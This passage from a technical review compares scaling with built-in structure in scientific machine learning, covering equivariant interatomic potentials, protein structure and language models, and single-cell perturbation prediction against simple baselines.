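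A better training signal can reduce how much training models without built-in symmetry need. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a plain transformer together with a small second network that had to predict how the transformer's internal encoding of a molecule would change when the molecule rotated. After five passes over 1 million molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 meV/Å using rotated copies alone. With 4 million molecules, the two methods had similar energy errors, though the new one still had lower force errors.

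Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw no such benefit from their penalty, which acted only on the final predictions. Guiding the internal encoding may work better, but the two experiments are hard to compare. After five passes, Elhag and colleagues still reported force errors more than ten times those of the billion-parameter transformer, so their result mainly shows faster learning early in training.

Differences in model size could have biased these comparisons for or against built-in symmetry. A single graphics chip limited the size of the largest networks in the scaling study, and unconstrained models may need to be much larger to do well. On the other hand, the eSEN model that the plain transformer nearly matched had only 6 million parameters. If the best model size grows with the square root of compute, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, a larger eSEN might have made better use of the same compute budget.

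Averaging over rotations does not explain the conflict. A user can run an unconstrained model on several rotated copies of a structure, rotate the predictions back and average them. In the scaling study, this lowered the error by a constant factor but left the scaling exponent unchanged. For the large PET model, it notably improved only one benchmark measure, the distance between predicted and correct atomic positions in a crystal, which fell from 0.070 to 0.060.

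None of these studies measured the scaling exponents of eSEN and a strong unconstrained model on the same data and over the same range of compute. That comparison would do the most to settle whether the advantage of built-in symmetry grows, stays constant or disappears with scale. Cranmer's suggestion that exact constraints make training harder could also help explain PET's results, but Bigi and colleagues did not test it.

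### Low test error and useful simulations

A model with a low average error can still fail in a simulation, and energy conservation is the clearest example. PET models that predicted forces directly often had test errors as low as, or lower than, energy-conserving versions that calculated forces by differentiating the energy. But the direct models did consistently worse on practical tasks. On one benchmark, the error in predicting how strongly a material resists shearing was 23.0 gigapascals for the direct version and 8.7 for the energy-conserving one. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for pretraining, or alongside energy-conserving forces in a simulation.

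This supports building in energy conservation, which developers can do without building in rotational symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues adapted their transformer to compute forces by differentiating its predicted energy. The adapted model conserved energy in simulations of five molecules, while the energy drifted in the version that predicted forces directly. However, the adaptation made training less stable.

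Small errors in rotational symmetry are usually less harmful, but they can change a result unexpectedly. Titanium has one crystal form that is stable only at high temperature. In a calculation that leaves out heat, its atoms should be able to move into a more stable arrangement. But the starting structure is so symmetrical that an exactly equivariant model predicts zero force on every atom, so the atoms don't move. PET's small errors produce slight forces, and the crystal relaxes into another form. That may be what a researcher wants when searching for stable materials, but not when studying the original crystal.

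Software can also misidentify the symmetry of a slightly distorted crystal. Bigi and colleagues relaxed 256,963 structures with the energy-conserving PET model. Software detected the original symmetry in 70% of them with a standard tolerance of 0.01 Å, and in 88% with a tolerance of 0.1 Å. With direct forces, the same change in tolerance raised the share from 16% to 81%. Most of the distortions were therefore tiny. Users can also force a structure to keep its symmetry.

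The plain transformer has had less practical testing. In simulations of ten molecules, it reproduced the distribution of distances between atoms better than two small eSEN models did. However, the reference distances came from a simulation run with a larger network, UMA, not from a quantum calculation. Simulating ten molecules for 100 picoseconds is also too small a test to show that the model is generally reliable.

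### Beyond energies and forces

Some properties have a more complicated relation to rotation than energies and forces do. In October 2026, the Lausanne laboratory that developed PET tested it on several of these in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), including how a molecule's charge is distributed, how its atoms respond to a magnetic field and the density of its electrons. Parts of these properties have fine directional patterns, which equivariant networks can represent exactly. But the computation required rises steeply as the patterns get finer, so designers often leave out the finest ones.

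Abbott and colleagues showed that this shortcut can reduce accuracy. They trained networks on a single structure of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. When an equivariant network called MACE lacked the finer patterns, its predictions for the corresponding parts of the target were often no better than predicting zero. The complete MACE succeeded, and so did nearly all the PET models. The smallest PET was also 1.7 times as fast as a complete MACE of the same size. Simplifying an architecture to save compute can therefore exclude the right answer, even if the architecture still respects a correct symmetry.

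Larger PET models made smaller errors and broke the symmetry less. But for the finer parts of the electron density, the symmetry error fell at a similar rate to the rest of the error. From 2.8 million to 65 million parameters, it fell by a factor of three to four but remained at least half as large as the rest.

These errors had little effect on most of the practical results. The team predicted infrared and Raman spectra, which show how molecules absorb and scatter light, for 7,184 molecules and compared them with spectra from quantum calculations. The average match was between 0.994 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and an equivariant MACE model scored 0.996. The worst predictions changed more than others when the molecule was rotated, but averaging over 24 orientations clearly improved only one of them. Most failures involved kinds of molecules that were rare in the training data, such as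 a family of phosphorus compounds with only one example. For those molecules, more varied training data would probably help more than exact symmetry.

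## Protein models: specialised modules removed, and what replaced them

Developers have built much more knowledge about molecules into protein models than facts about rotation, and since 2021 they have been removing some of that knowledge.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the order of the amino acids. Reading the order is cheap, but measuring the shape takes slow laboratory work. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, supplied fewer than 200,000 training examples for recent models, while databases of amino acid sequences hold billions of entries.

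### Why related sequences reveal shape

Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes, even where their amino acids differ. Suppose positions 10 and 50 in a chain touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that makes both charges negative pushes the two positions apart and may spoil the fold. Natural selection tends to remove that mutation unless a second one makes the other position positive. Across many species, the two positions therefore change together. A program can detect this pattern and use it as evidence that the positions are close in space, although they are 40 places apart in the chain.

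To make such patterns visible, researchers build a multiple sequence alignment, which puts related sequences in rows so that matching positions line up. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the alignments for AlphaFold 2 drew on a huge database of proteins from environmental samples, which the biologist Martin Steinegger had suggested using. More data therefore contributed to AlphaFold 2's success, as did its architecture.

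### What AlphaFold 2 built in and AlphaFold 3 dropped

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) was the first program to predict the shapes of single proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. It starts from an alignment and builds a table with one entry for every pair of residues (amino acids in the chain). Each entry is a list of 128 numbers describing how the two residues relate. The network's 48 layers pass information back and forth between the alignment and the table.

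Distances obey the triangle inequality. If residue i is 5 Å from residue k, and k is 6 Å from residue j, then i and j are at most 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 encourages consistency with this rule in its table of residue pairs through triangle updates, which revise the entry for i and j using the entries for i and k and for j and k, for every k. A chain of 500 residues has 250,000 pairs and 125 million such combinations, and doubling its length multiplies the combinations by eight.

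*Match and Correct* (2026) describes the triangle operations as key components of accurate prediction, but the gain from some of them may be modest. According to *Navigating committor landscape of biomolecules with a general pairwise interaction model* (2026), one type, the multiplicative update, improves accuracy by a few percentage points but requires substantial computation.

The last part of AlphaFold 2, the structure module, converts the table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid object with a position and an orientation, and its calculations give the same answer however the whole protein is rotated.

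AlphaFold 3 (2024) also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaced the structure module with a fairly standard transformer that starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. This transformer has no built-in rotational symmetry, unlike the structure module, which resembles the equivariant networks used in atomic simulation. AlphaFold 3 kept the alignment, the pair table and the triangle operations, which are specific to proteins and their evolution, in a stack of layers called the Pairformer.

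### A folding model made of standard transformers

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model from Apple, goes further, with no alignment, pair table or triangle updates. It generates a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, much as an image generator produces a picture from a caption.

During training, the program mixes a protein's true atom positions x with random positions ε:

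x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network takes x_t and the sequence as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the protein. An extra term in the loss penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms. To fold a new protein, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Wang and colleagues rotated the training structures at random so that the network would learn rotational symmetry.

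The largest SimpleFold model has 3 billion parameters. The table compares it with earlier models by average TM-score, which measures how well the predicted overall shape matches the actual one (1 is a perfect match). The CAMEO22 test set has 183 proteins. The CASP14 test set, from the 2020 round of a biennial prediction contest, has 70 proteins and is harder.

| Model | Source of evolutionary information | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
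|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Alignment | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| AlphaFlow | Alignment | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | Language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| ESMFold | Language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| RoseTTAFold | Alignment | 0.780 | 0.654 |

SimpleFold comes within 3% of AlphaFold 2 on the easier set but is far behind on the harder one, CASP14. ESMFold is a more informative comparison, because it also gets its evolutionary information from a language model but keeps a pair table and triangle updates. SimpleFold is slightly worse than ESMFold on one set and slightly better on the other. The large drop on CASP14 is between AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so doing without an alignment seems to reduce accuracy more than doing without triangle updates. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this attribution is rough.

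SimpleFold's CASP14 score rose from 0.611 to 0.712 as the model grew from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the same structures. Its distance from a perfect score fell from 0.389 to 0.288, which corresponds to a power law in parameter count with an exponent of about 0.11. At that rate, SimpleFold would need roughly 300 times as many parameters as the 1.6-billion-parameter model to match AlphaFold 2. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.720, but it was also trained on over four times as much data, so model size may not explain the further gain.

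SimpleFold has a clearer advantage on the many proteins that move between several shapes. On proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule, it matched the two known shapes better than AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained to generate varied structures (0.893 against 0.864). However, when both models received extra training on simulations of moving proteins, AlphaFlow did better on 10 of 13 measures. Training a model to generate structures is the main reason it can produce several shapes, and this training works with either architecture.

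### Knowledge passed on through data

SimpleFold's architecture contains much less knowledge about proteins than AlphaFold 2's, but the model still gets some of that knowledge from its training data. Fewer than 2% of the structures used to train the largest model came from experiments. The rest, about 9 million, were distilled, meaning that two earlier models, AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, had predicted them. Both earlier models have pair tables and triangle updates. The team also used their confidence scores to choose which predictions to keep.

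SimpleFold gets evolutionary information from ESM2, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on tens of millions of protein sequences. ESM2's description of each sequence draws on what it learned about protein families during training, and SimpleFold uses this instead of looking up the protein's relatives. The design also keeps some built-in chemistry. A rule-based program supplies the typical shape of each amino acid, and attention in the atom-level layers covers only nearby parts of the chain.

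The result is still not trivial, because it was not obvious that a standard transformer could learn so much from examples, and AlphaFold 2 itself trained partly on its own predictions. Given millions of good structures, a simple network that runs on a laptop can learn most of what the specialised modules contribute. The experiment does not show that a simple network could have performed as well before specialised models had supplied those structures. Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter version on experimental structures alone, and adding distilled structures tended to improve it. But they did not train an AlphaFold-style network on the same experimental structures, so we cannot tell from their results how much the specialised modules help when data are scarce.

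Researchers had to build AlphaFold 2, a data-efficient specialised model, before they could produce the data to train a general model like SimpleFold. Another field with 160,000 measurements and no equivalent of AlphaFold 2 therefore cannot copy SimpleFold's method.

### A wider pair table

ByteDance instead enlarged the specialised part. In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a 432-million-parameter model similar to AlphaFold 3 and tried three ways of making it bigger: doubling the Pairformer from 48 to 96 layers, doubling the transformer that produces coordinates from 24 to 48 layers, and widening each entry in the pair table from 128 numbers to 256 and then 512.

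Widening the pair table from 128 to 256 gave the largest gain, even though the resulting model had fewer parameters (533 million) than the deeper versions (582 million and 706 million). Widening it further to 512 brought a smaller gain and made training less stable. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the width of the pair table is the main bottleneck. They think more layers add little because AlphaFold-style models already run the same layers several times, feeding the output back in. However, they widened the part that processes alignments at the same time, so the wider table may not account for all of the improvement.

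The final model was also trained on 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental ones. Nearly all the additions were AlphaFold 2 predictions. The team says it used them because the general transformer introduced in AlphaFold 3 lacks AlphaFold 2's built-in symmetries and may need far more examples to generalise. When the researchers removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell immediately.

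SeedFold-Linear is a somewhat narrower version of SeedFold, with a simplified form of triangle attention that needs less memory. The table gives results on FoldBench, a set of structures published after the training data. Scores for single proteins measure local accuracy from 0 to 1, and the others are success rates.

| Task | AlphaFold 3 | SeedFold | SeedFold-Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
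| Protein with protein | 72.9% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| Antibody with its target | 47.9% | 53.2% | 46.9% |
| Protein with small molecule | 64.9% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Protein with RNA | 62.3% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Protein with DNA | 79.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% |

SeedFold is a good example of scaling a specialised architecture, but its gains over AlphaFold 3 are mostly small, and it does worse on DNA. The distilled data cover only single proteins, which may be part of the reason. SeedFold also shows that researchers don't always have to choose between structure and scale. A specialised design can have its own bottleneck, and a team that only adds layers may wrongly conclude that the design has stopped improving.

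### What the strongest systems of 2026 keep

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced IsoDDE, which predicts how proteins bind to drugs and antibodies. The company has not disclosed the architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relies on specialised modules. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* (2026) quotes the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who called IsoDDE a major advance and was especially struck by its accuracy on molecules unlike those in its training data. The company's president, Max Jaderberg, said its models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and credited a combination of compute, data and algorithms. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, judging by his own team's progress with public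 data.

In the November 2026 results of the CASP17 contest, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. According to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), the team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best structure. So a leading entry used additional related sequences and did not rely on one large general model.

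Published designs from 2026 also keep the pair table. *TerraBind* (2026), which predicts how strongly drugs bind, cuts the structure module from about 147 million parameters to 27 million but keeps 48 Pairformer layers. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) puts an ordinary transformer before seven Pairformer blocks with triangle updates. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) speeds up triangle attention with better code instead of removing it. A year after SimpleFold, other developers seem to think the triangle operations are worth the heavy computation they require.

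### Protein models trained on sequences alone

Scaling protein language models is the closest equivalent to scaling on text. ESM2, for example, learns by filling in hidden amino acids, without needing measured structures or sequence alignments. Meta released versions with 8 million to 15 billion parameters.

Researchers use these models to predict which mutations damage a protein, by comparing the probability the model gives the mutant amino acid with the probability it gives the natural one. If the natural one gets 0.30 and the mutant 0.03, the score is ln(0.03/0.30) = −2.3. A strongly negative score suggests harm.

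The standard test is ProteinGym, a collection of 217 experiments covering millions of mutated sequences. Its usual measure is the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ProtLingo*, list these scores:

| Model | Parameters | ProteinGym correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 150 million | 0.388 |
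| ESM2 | 650 million | 0.403 |
| ESM-1b | 650 million | 0.394 |
| CARP | 640 million | 0.369 |
| RITA XL | 1.2 billion | 0.373 |

Making the models larger stops helping beyond about a billion parameters. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested all six ESM2 models on 154 of the experiments, and the 650-million-parameter version beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion. *protein lms* (Rogozhnikov, 2026) summarises an analysis by the ProteinGym researcher Pascal Notin that found the same pattern in several model families, with performance levelling off after 1 billion parameters and declining after 5 billion.

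ProteinGym's average may hide differences because, as Carlin complains, it combines experiments on very different properties. But separate tests on therapeutic antibodies gave similar results. In *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, larger models were no better at predicting binding or clumping, and only marginally better at predicting stability under heat.

### Why larger models get worse

Hou and colleagues traced the decline to overconfidence. Larger models reach a lower training loss, which means they give higher probabilities to natural amino acids. A model that gave the natural amino acid 0.99 at every position and divided the remaining 0.01 equally among the other 19 would score every mutation about −7.5, so its scores could not be used to rank mutations by harm. A very weak model that gave all 20 amino acids the same probability would have the same problem, because it would score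 every mutation 0.

The smallest and largest ESM2 models both did poorly on PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer. About 20% of PTEN mutations are harmful. The 150-million-parameter model was best at separating these from harmless ones, with correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability, while the smallest and largest models scored below 0.3. Across all 154 experiments, accuracy peaked when a model gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, and models of every size did about equally well near that value.

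In the same study, large models continued to improve at predicting which replacement is best at a given position, but got worse at predicting which positions matter. Simple models fitted to the alignment of a single protein family did not show this decline as their confidence rose.

A shortage of data is another possible cause. ESM2 trained on about 65 million clusters of similar sequences. If a typical protein has 300 amino acids and each cluster counts once, the 15-billion-parameter model had about 1.3 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* also points out that ESM2's developers enlarged the model without enlarging the dataset. In *ProteomeLM*, a related model that reads an organism's full set of proteins, loss improved up to 112 million parameters but not at 328 million, and the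 study attributes the lack of improvement to overfitting.

The training task may also be a poor match for how the models are used. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* that models give abnormally high probabilities to sequences with repeated segments, because they can copy the pattern. Copying helps them predict the next hidden amino acid but has nothing to do with whether a protein works. Rogozhnikov also suggests that larger models memorise chance features of proteins' ancestry.

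### The case that scaling still works

One reply from supporters of scaling concerns the loss. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) points to studies in which the loss follows a power law, and argues that current models are undertrained and would improve substantially with further scaling. The ESM2 results contradict the claim that further scaling would help for predicting the effects of mutations. The claim holds up better for predicting structure, where Hou and colleagues accept that larger protein language models have helped.

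The stronger counterevidence comes from ProGen3, a family of protein-generating models. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained versions of up to 46 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion amino acids from a curated set of 3.4 billion proteins. According to Rogozhnikov's review, larger versions generated proteins from more families, and after further training on laboratory measurements, their predictions usually kept improving with size. Without that training, accuracy often peaked at about 3 billion parameters. ProGen3 had about 33 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of sequences cannot fully explain the plateau. The results suggest that large models store useful extra information but need training on measurements to use it.

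Ankh3 is another exception, since its 6-billion-parameter model did better overall than its 2-billion-parameter model. Rogozhnikov cautions that Ankh3's tests are hard to compare with those of other models.

### More sequences or better information

In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) varied the training data instead of the model size. They used 14 copies of a small model, AMPLIFY, each trained on a different yearly snapshot of the same sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy on ProteinGym rose and fell from year to year and peaked at 0.38. It declined between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained a billion sequences.

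The team concludes that the models have not reached saturation, because their accuracy still depends on which sequences are added. The results equally support a less hopeful interpretation, that most new sequences add little for this task. Proteins with many known relatives tended to benefit from later snapshots, while those with few did not. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, beta-lactamase, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. A simple model trained on one laboratory experiment also reached about 0.6 on the others, but this comparison overstates the value of the laboratory data because the experiments measured nearly the same mutations.

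Rogozhnikov notes that the leading approaches on ProteinGym combine alignments with three-dimensional structures, and that even simple methods that do this beat language models with billions of parameters. ProSST, which led the rankings in early 2026, takes a protein's structure as an input and works best at about 110 million parameters. AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the structures ProSST was trained on, so here too a specialised model supplied training data.

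Training on measured mutation effects improves predictions most directly. Spinner and colleagues fitted a linear model to AMPLIFY's encodings, and the average correlation rose to 0.52 with labels for 10% of the mutations in an experiment and to about 0.675 with labels for 80%. These figures are somewhat inflated because different mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and test sets. When the team kept the positions separate, adding labelled data still improved predictions consistently, but using a model pretrained on a later snapshot did not.

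## Single-cell biology: whether abundant data can stand in for scarce data

Like protein researchers, cell biologists have plenty of one kind of data and very little of the kind they most need. Public databases hold measurements of more than 100 million individual cells, most of them undisturbed. But drug developers want to know how a cell will respond to a disturbance, such as switching off a gene, and each gene requires a separate experiment. Researchers have therefore trained large transformers on the undisturbed cells, hoping the models will learn enough biology to predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

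### Gene activity in single cells

A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes but use different sets of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, so the number of RNA molecules from a gene shows how active it is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these molecules in one cell at a time and produces a list of about 20,000 numbers for each cell, one per gene. The counts are noisy because the method catches only some of the RNA, and many counts are zero. Researchers usually adjust the counts for the cell's total count and take logarithms.

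A single-cell foundation model typically treats each gene as a token. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the most popular training task, in which the program hides 10% to 30% of the genes and the model predicts their activity from the rest. One of the best-known models, scGPT, has 50 million parameters, and another, UCE, has 650 million. An older type of network, scVI, typically has one or two million.

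A perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as treating it with a drug or using CRISPR to turn a gene up or down. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. Instead, they compare perturbed cells with untreated ones, called controls. About 20,000 genes make roughly 200 million pairs, and the effect of perturbing a pair can differ between cell types.

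The table shows the sizes of four datasets that Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerturbDiff*, used to train and test a perturbation model.

| Dataset | Cells | Perturbations | Cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellxGene (atlas) | 60.9 million | None | 662 |
| Tahoe-100M | 101.2 million | 1,137 drug and dose combinations | 50 |
| PBMC | 9.7 million | 90 immune signalling proteins | 18 |
| Replogle | 0.6 million | 2,023 genes | 4 |

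The number of cells overstates how much a model can learn about perturbations. Measuring 1,000 cells with the same gene switched off gives a precise estimate of only one effect. The Tahoe-100M dataset has 101 million cells but at most 56,850 combinations of treatment and cell type, and the Replogle dataset has about 8,000 combinations.

### Seven deep models against simple addition

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) is the best-known test of these models. It compared seven deep-learning models, of which five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two, GEARS and CPA, were designed for perturbations. Three of the foundation models were not built for this task, so the team added a linear step that turned their encodings into predictions of gene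 activity.

The data came from a leukaemia cell line in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits and measured error as the distance between predicted and observed values for the 1,000 most active genes.

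The main baseline adds the two separate effects:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y is the logarithm of a gene's activity. Suppose y is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 when gene A is turned up and 2.5 when gene B is turned up. The baseline's prediction when both are turned up is 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5. The baseline has no adjustable parameters and uses no data on pairs, but all seven deep models had substantially larger errors. Other error measures gave the same overall result.

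Addition works well because most genes respond to a pair by roughly the sum of the separate effects. Biologists would most like a model to find the exceptions, which are called interactions. The team identified 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. In the example above, addition predicts a rise of 1.5, so a measured rise of only 0.8 would be a buffering interaction, and a rise of 2.4 would be a synergistic one.

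The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, so the team used another baseline that always predicts no change from the control. In the example it predicts 2.0, which is 1.5 below the sum. It so predicts an interaction whenever the sum of the two separate effects is large. None of the deep models identified interactions better than this baseline. It probably works as well as it does because buffering was about four times as common as synergy. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering, and their few predictions of synergy were rarely correct. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

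The team asked the models' developers to check its code, so the team is less likely to have run the models incorrectly. But it limited further training to three days per model, and the data came mostly from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately left out of their training set.

### Which kind of pretraining helped

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that the models had never seen perturbed. One baseline was the average of all the perturbed profiles in the training data. The other was a linear model:

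Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the activity of every measured gene under every perturbation, and b holds each gene's average activity. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, and W is a small fitted table that combines them. None of the deep models in this test consistently beat either baseline.

The team could also use the linear model to test which data are worth pretraining on, because G and P can come from any source. When they took G from scGPT or scFoundation, which were pretrained on tens of millions of atlas cells, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat a version whose G and P came from the small training set alone. When they instead took P from perturbation experiments in a different cell line, which covered at most a few hundred thousand cells, the linear model consistently beat everything else.

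Pretraining therefore helped when the pretraining data contained perturbations. But the successful version had an easier problem, because someone had already perturbed the same gene in another cell line. Its predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. This is good evidence that perturbation effects carry over between cell lines, but it does not solve the problem of predicting the effects of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before.

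### A larger dataset and recorded knowledge

In February 2026, Cole, Huizing and colleagues at the company GenBio AI published a more favourable result in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They tested more than 600 models, some of them the company's own. They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the leukaemia dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze's team had used for gene pairs, but clear differences appeared on a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbed genes in each of four cell lines.

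Their main method takes a list of numbers describing each gene, called an embedding, from an existing model. To predict the effect of an unseen gene, it finds the genes with the most similar embeddings and averages their measured effects. In one cell line, the best embedding closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental noise. A network that combined many embeddings reached that limit in two of the four cell lines.

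The ten best embeddings all came from recorded biological knowledge, such as networks of interacting proteins, catalogues of gene functions and written descriptions of genes. Atlas models did worse. Among them, scGPT and GenBio's AIDO.Cell clearly beat a standard statistical summary of the untreated cells, and larger versions of AIDO.Cell did better than smaller ones. But TranscriptFormer, which was pretrained on 112 million cells, ranked about the same as random numbers.

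The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cole and colleagues use "foundation model" broadly enough to include a network trained on a database of protein interactions. Both studies found that atlas pretraining gave modest benefits at best. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from eight methods and six datasets. A random forest, an older technique that averages many decision trees, performed best overall when it used a catalogue of gene functions and second best when it used scFoundation's embeddings.

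Recorded knowledge has also helped a deep model beat simple addition. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, November 2026) describes a plain network without attention that uses protein interactions, gene descriptions and protein sequences. It trained on single perturbations from the same leukaemia dataset and predicted the effects of 111 pairs. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.853, against 0.833 for addition, and its average error was 16% lower. Addition was still better at producing predictions closer to the correct pair than to the others. So the 2025 result no longer holds for every deep model, but the improvement is small and did not require a large transformer.

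### Known perturbations in new cells

State, a transformer published in the journal *Cell* in 2026, addresses the different problem of predicting how a perturbation seen in some cell types will affect another type. It learns from perturbation data. During training, it compares whole groups of predicted and measured cells, which avoids pairing each perturbed cell with an arbitrary control.

Other teams' tests of State had mixed results. Yuan and colleagues treat it as the strongest earlier model, and on the small Replogle dataset it beat a version of their own model that had no pretraining. But on PBMC it predicted that most genes would change significantly, including many that did not. Cole's team found that a simple network roughly matched or beat State in three of six comparisons. Replacing the network's information about each perturbation with an arbitrary label made little difference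 in most tests, so the network's success came mainly from the perturbation data.

Predictions for a cell line absent from the training data are still poor. Bendidi and colleagues trained OCCAM, State, PerturbDiff and two other deep models on three cell lines and tested them on embryonic stem cells. The models' average errors in gene activity ranged from 0.142 to 0.200. Assuming the perturbation had no effect, and predicting the average untreated stem cell, gave an error of 0.014. The stem-cell experiment also used a different laboratory method, which may account for part of the failure. The models partly predicted which genes rise and fall, but copying the effect measured in other cell lines gave a higher correlation than any of the models.

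### Metrics that reward the average

Some critics think simple baselines score well because of the metrics commonly used. Many perturbations produce the same general response, such as signs of stress, so a model can earn a high score by predicting only that response.

Suppose one perturbation changes four genes by 2, 2, 1 and 0, and another changes them by 2, 2, 0 and 1. The average response is 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Its correlation with each true response is 0.90, although it contains no information about how they differ. A discrimination score avoids this problem by measuring whether a prediction is closer to the response it was meant to match than to the responses to other perturbations. Random guessing scores 0.5.

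This criticism also applies to deep models, which can score well by learning the shared response. But it weakens the claim that an average is as good as a trained model. In tests by Yuan's team, the average did reasonably well on PBMC, but on Tahoe-100M it was close to random at identifying which genes changed. A linear model was competitive on Tahoe-100M, but its discrimination scores fell to about 0.5 on Replogle.

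Noise in the control cells can inflate correlations too. Researchers usually subtract the same control average from both the prediction and the measurement. If that average is too high for one gene, the predicted and measured changes both come out too low, so they appear to agree. Bendidi's team avoided this by using separate control cells for the two calculations.

Panagopoulos and colleagues found another problem in how researchers count the genes that a model predicts will change. Many models predict one average profile for each perturbation, and the scoring program copies it to stand in for a group of cells. The copies have no natural variation, so even tiny changes appear reliable in a statistical test. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, this inflates the test statistic by a factor of about 7.6. Precision, a common metric, was especially sensitive to this problem. When the team scored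 the 4,000 most strongly changed genes, or as many as were available, instead of the top 50, the top-ranked method changed in 87% of comparisons. A ranking based on one metric is therefore weak evidence that a model is better.

### Simple models on other tasks

Simple methods also compete with foundation models on tasks other than predicting the effects of perturbations. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, tested cell-type identification, the detection of COVID-19 infection and the transfer of cell-type labels between species. For the first two tasks, they ranked the genes within each cell by activity, compressed the result with a standard linear method and fitted a linear classifier. They fitted the same type of classifier to foundation models' embeddings, using the same data splits. The simple methods matched or came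 close to the best results across these tasks and did better on cell types and species absent from the training data.

They used the foundation models without further training, which may understate what the models can do. The 2026 review by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describes mixed results when developers adapt them. In one study, pretraining on more than 20 million cells helped on small or unfamiliar datasets but not on data similar to the training set. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six foundation models and found that none was best across tasks. The version of scGPT it tested agreed closely with experts on broad cell types in the aorta (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on closely related immune cells (0.47).

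Souza and Mehta suggest why methods that worked for proteins may work less well for cells. Protein sequence data are accurate and contain almost all the information needed to determine a protein's shape. RNA counts, however, are noisy and vary between laboratories. A cell's behaviour also depends on signals from its surroundings and on changes that happen after it has made its RNA, and a larger model cannot recover information that the RNA counts do not contain.

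### A smooth scaling law and an uneven return

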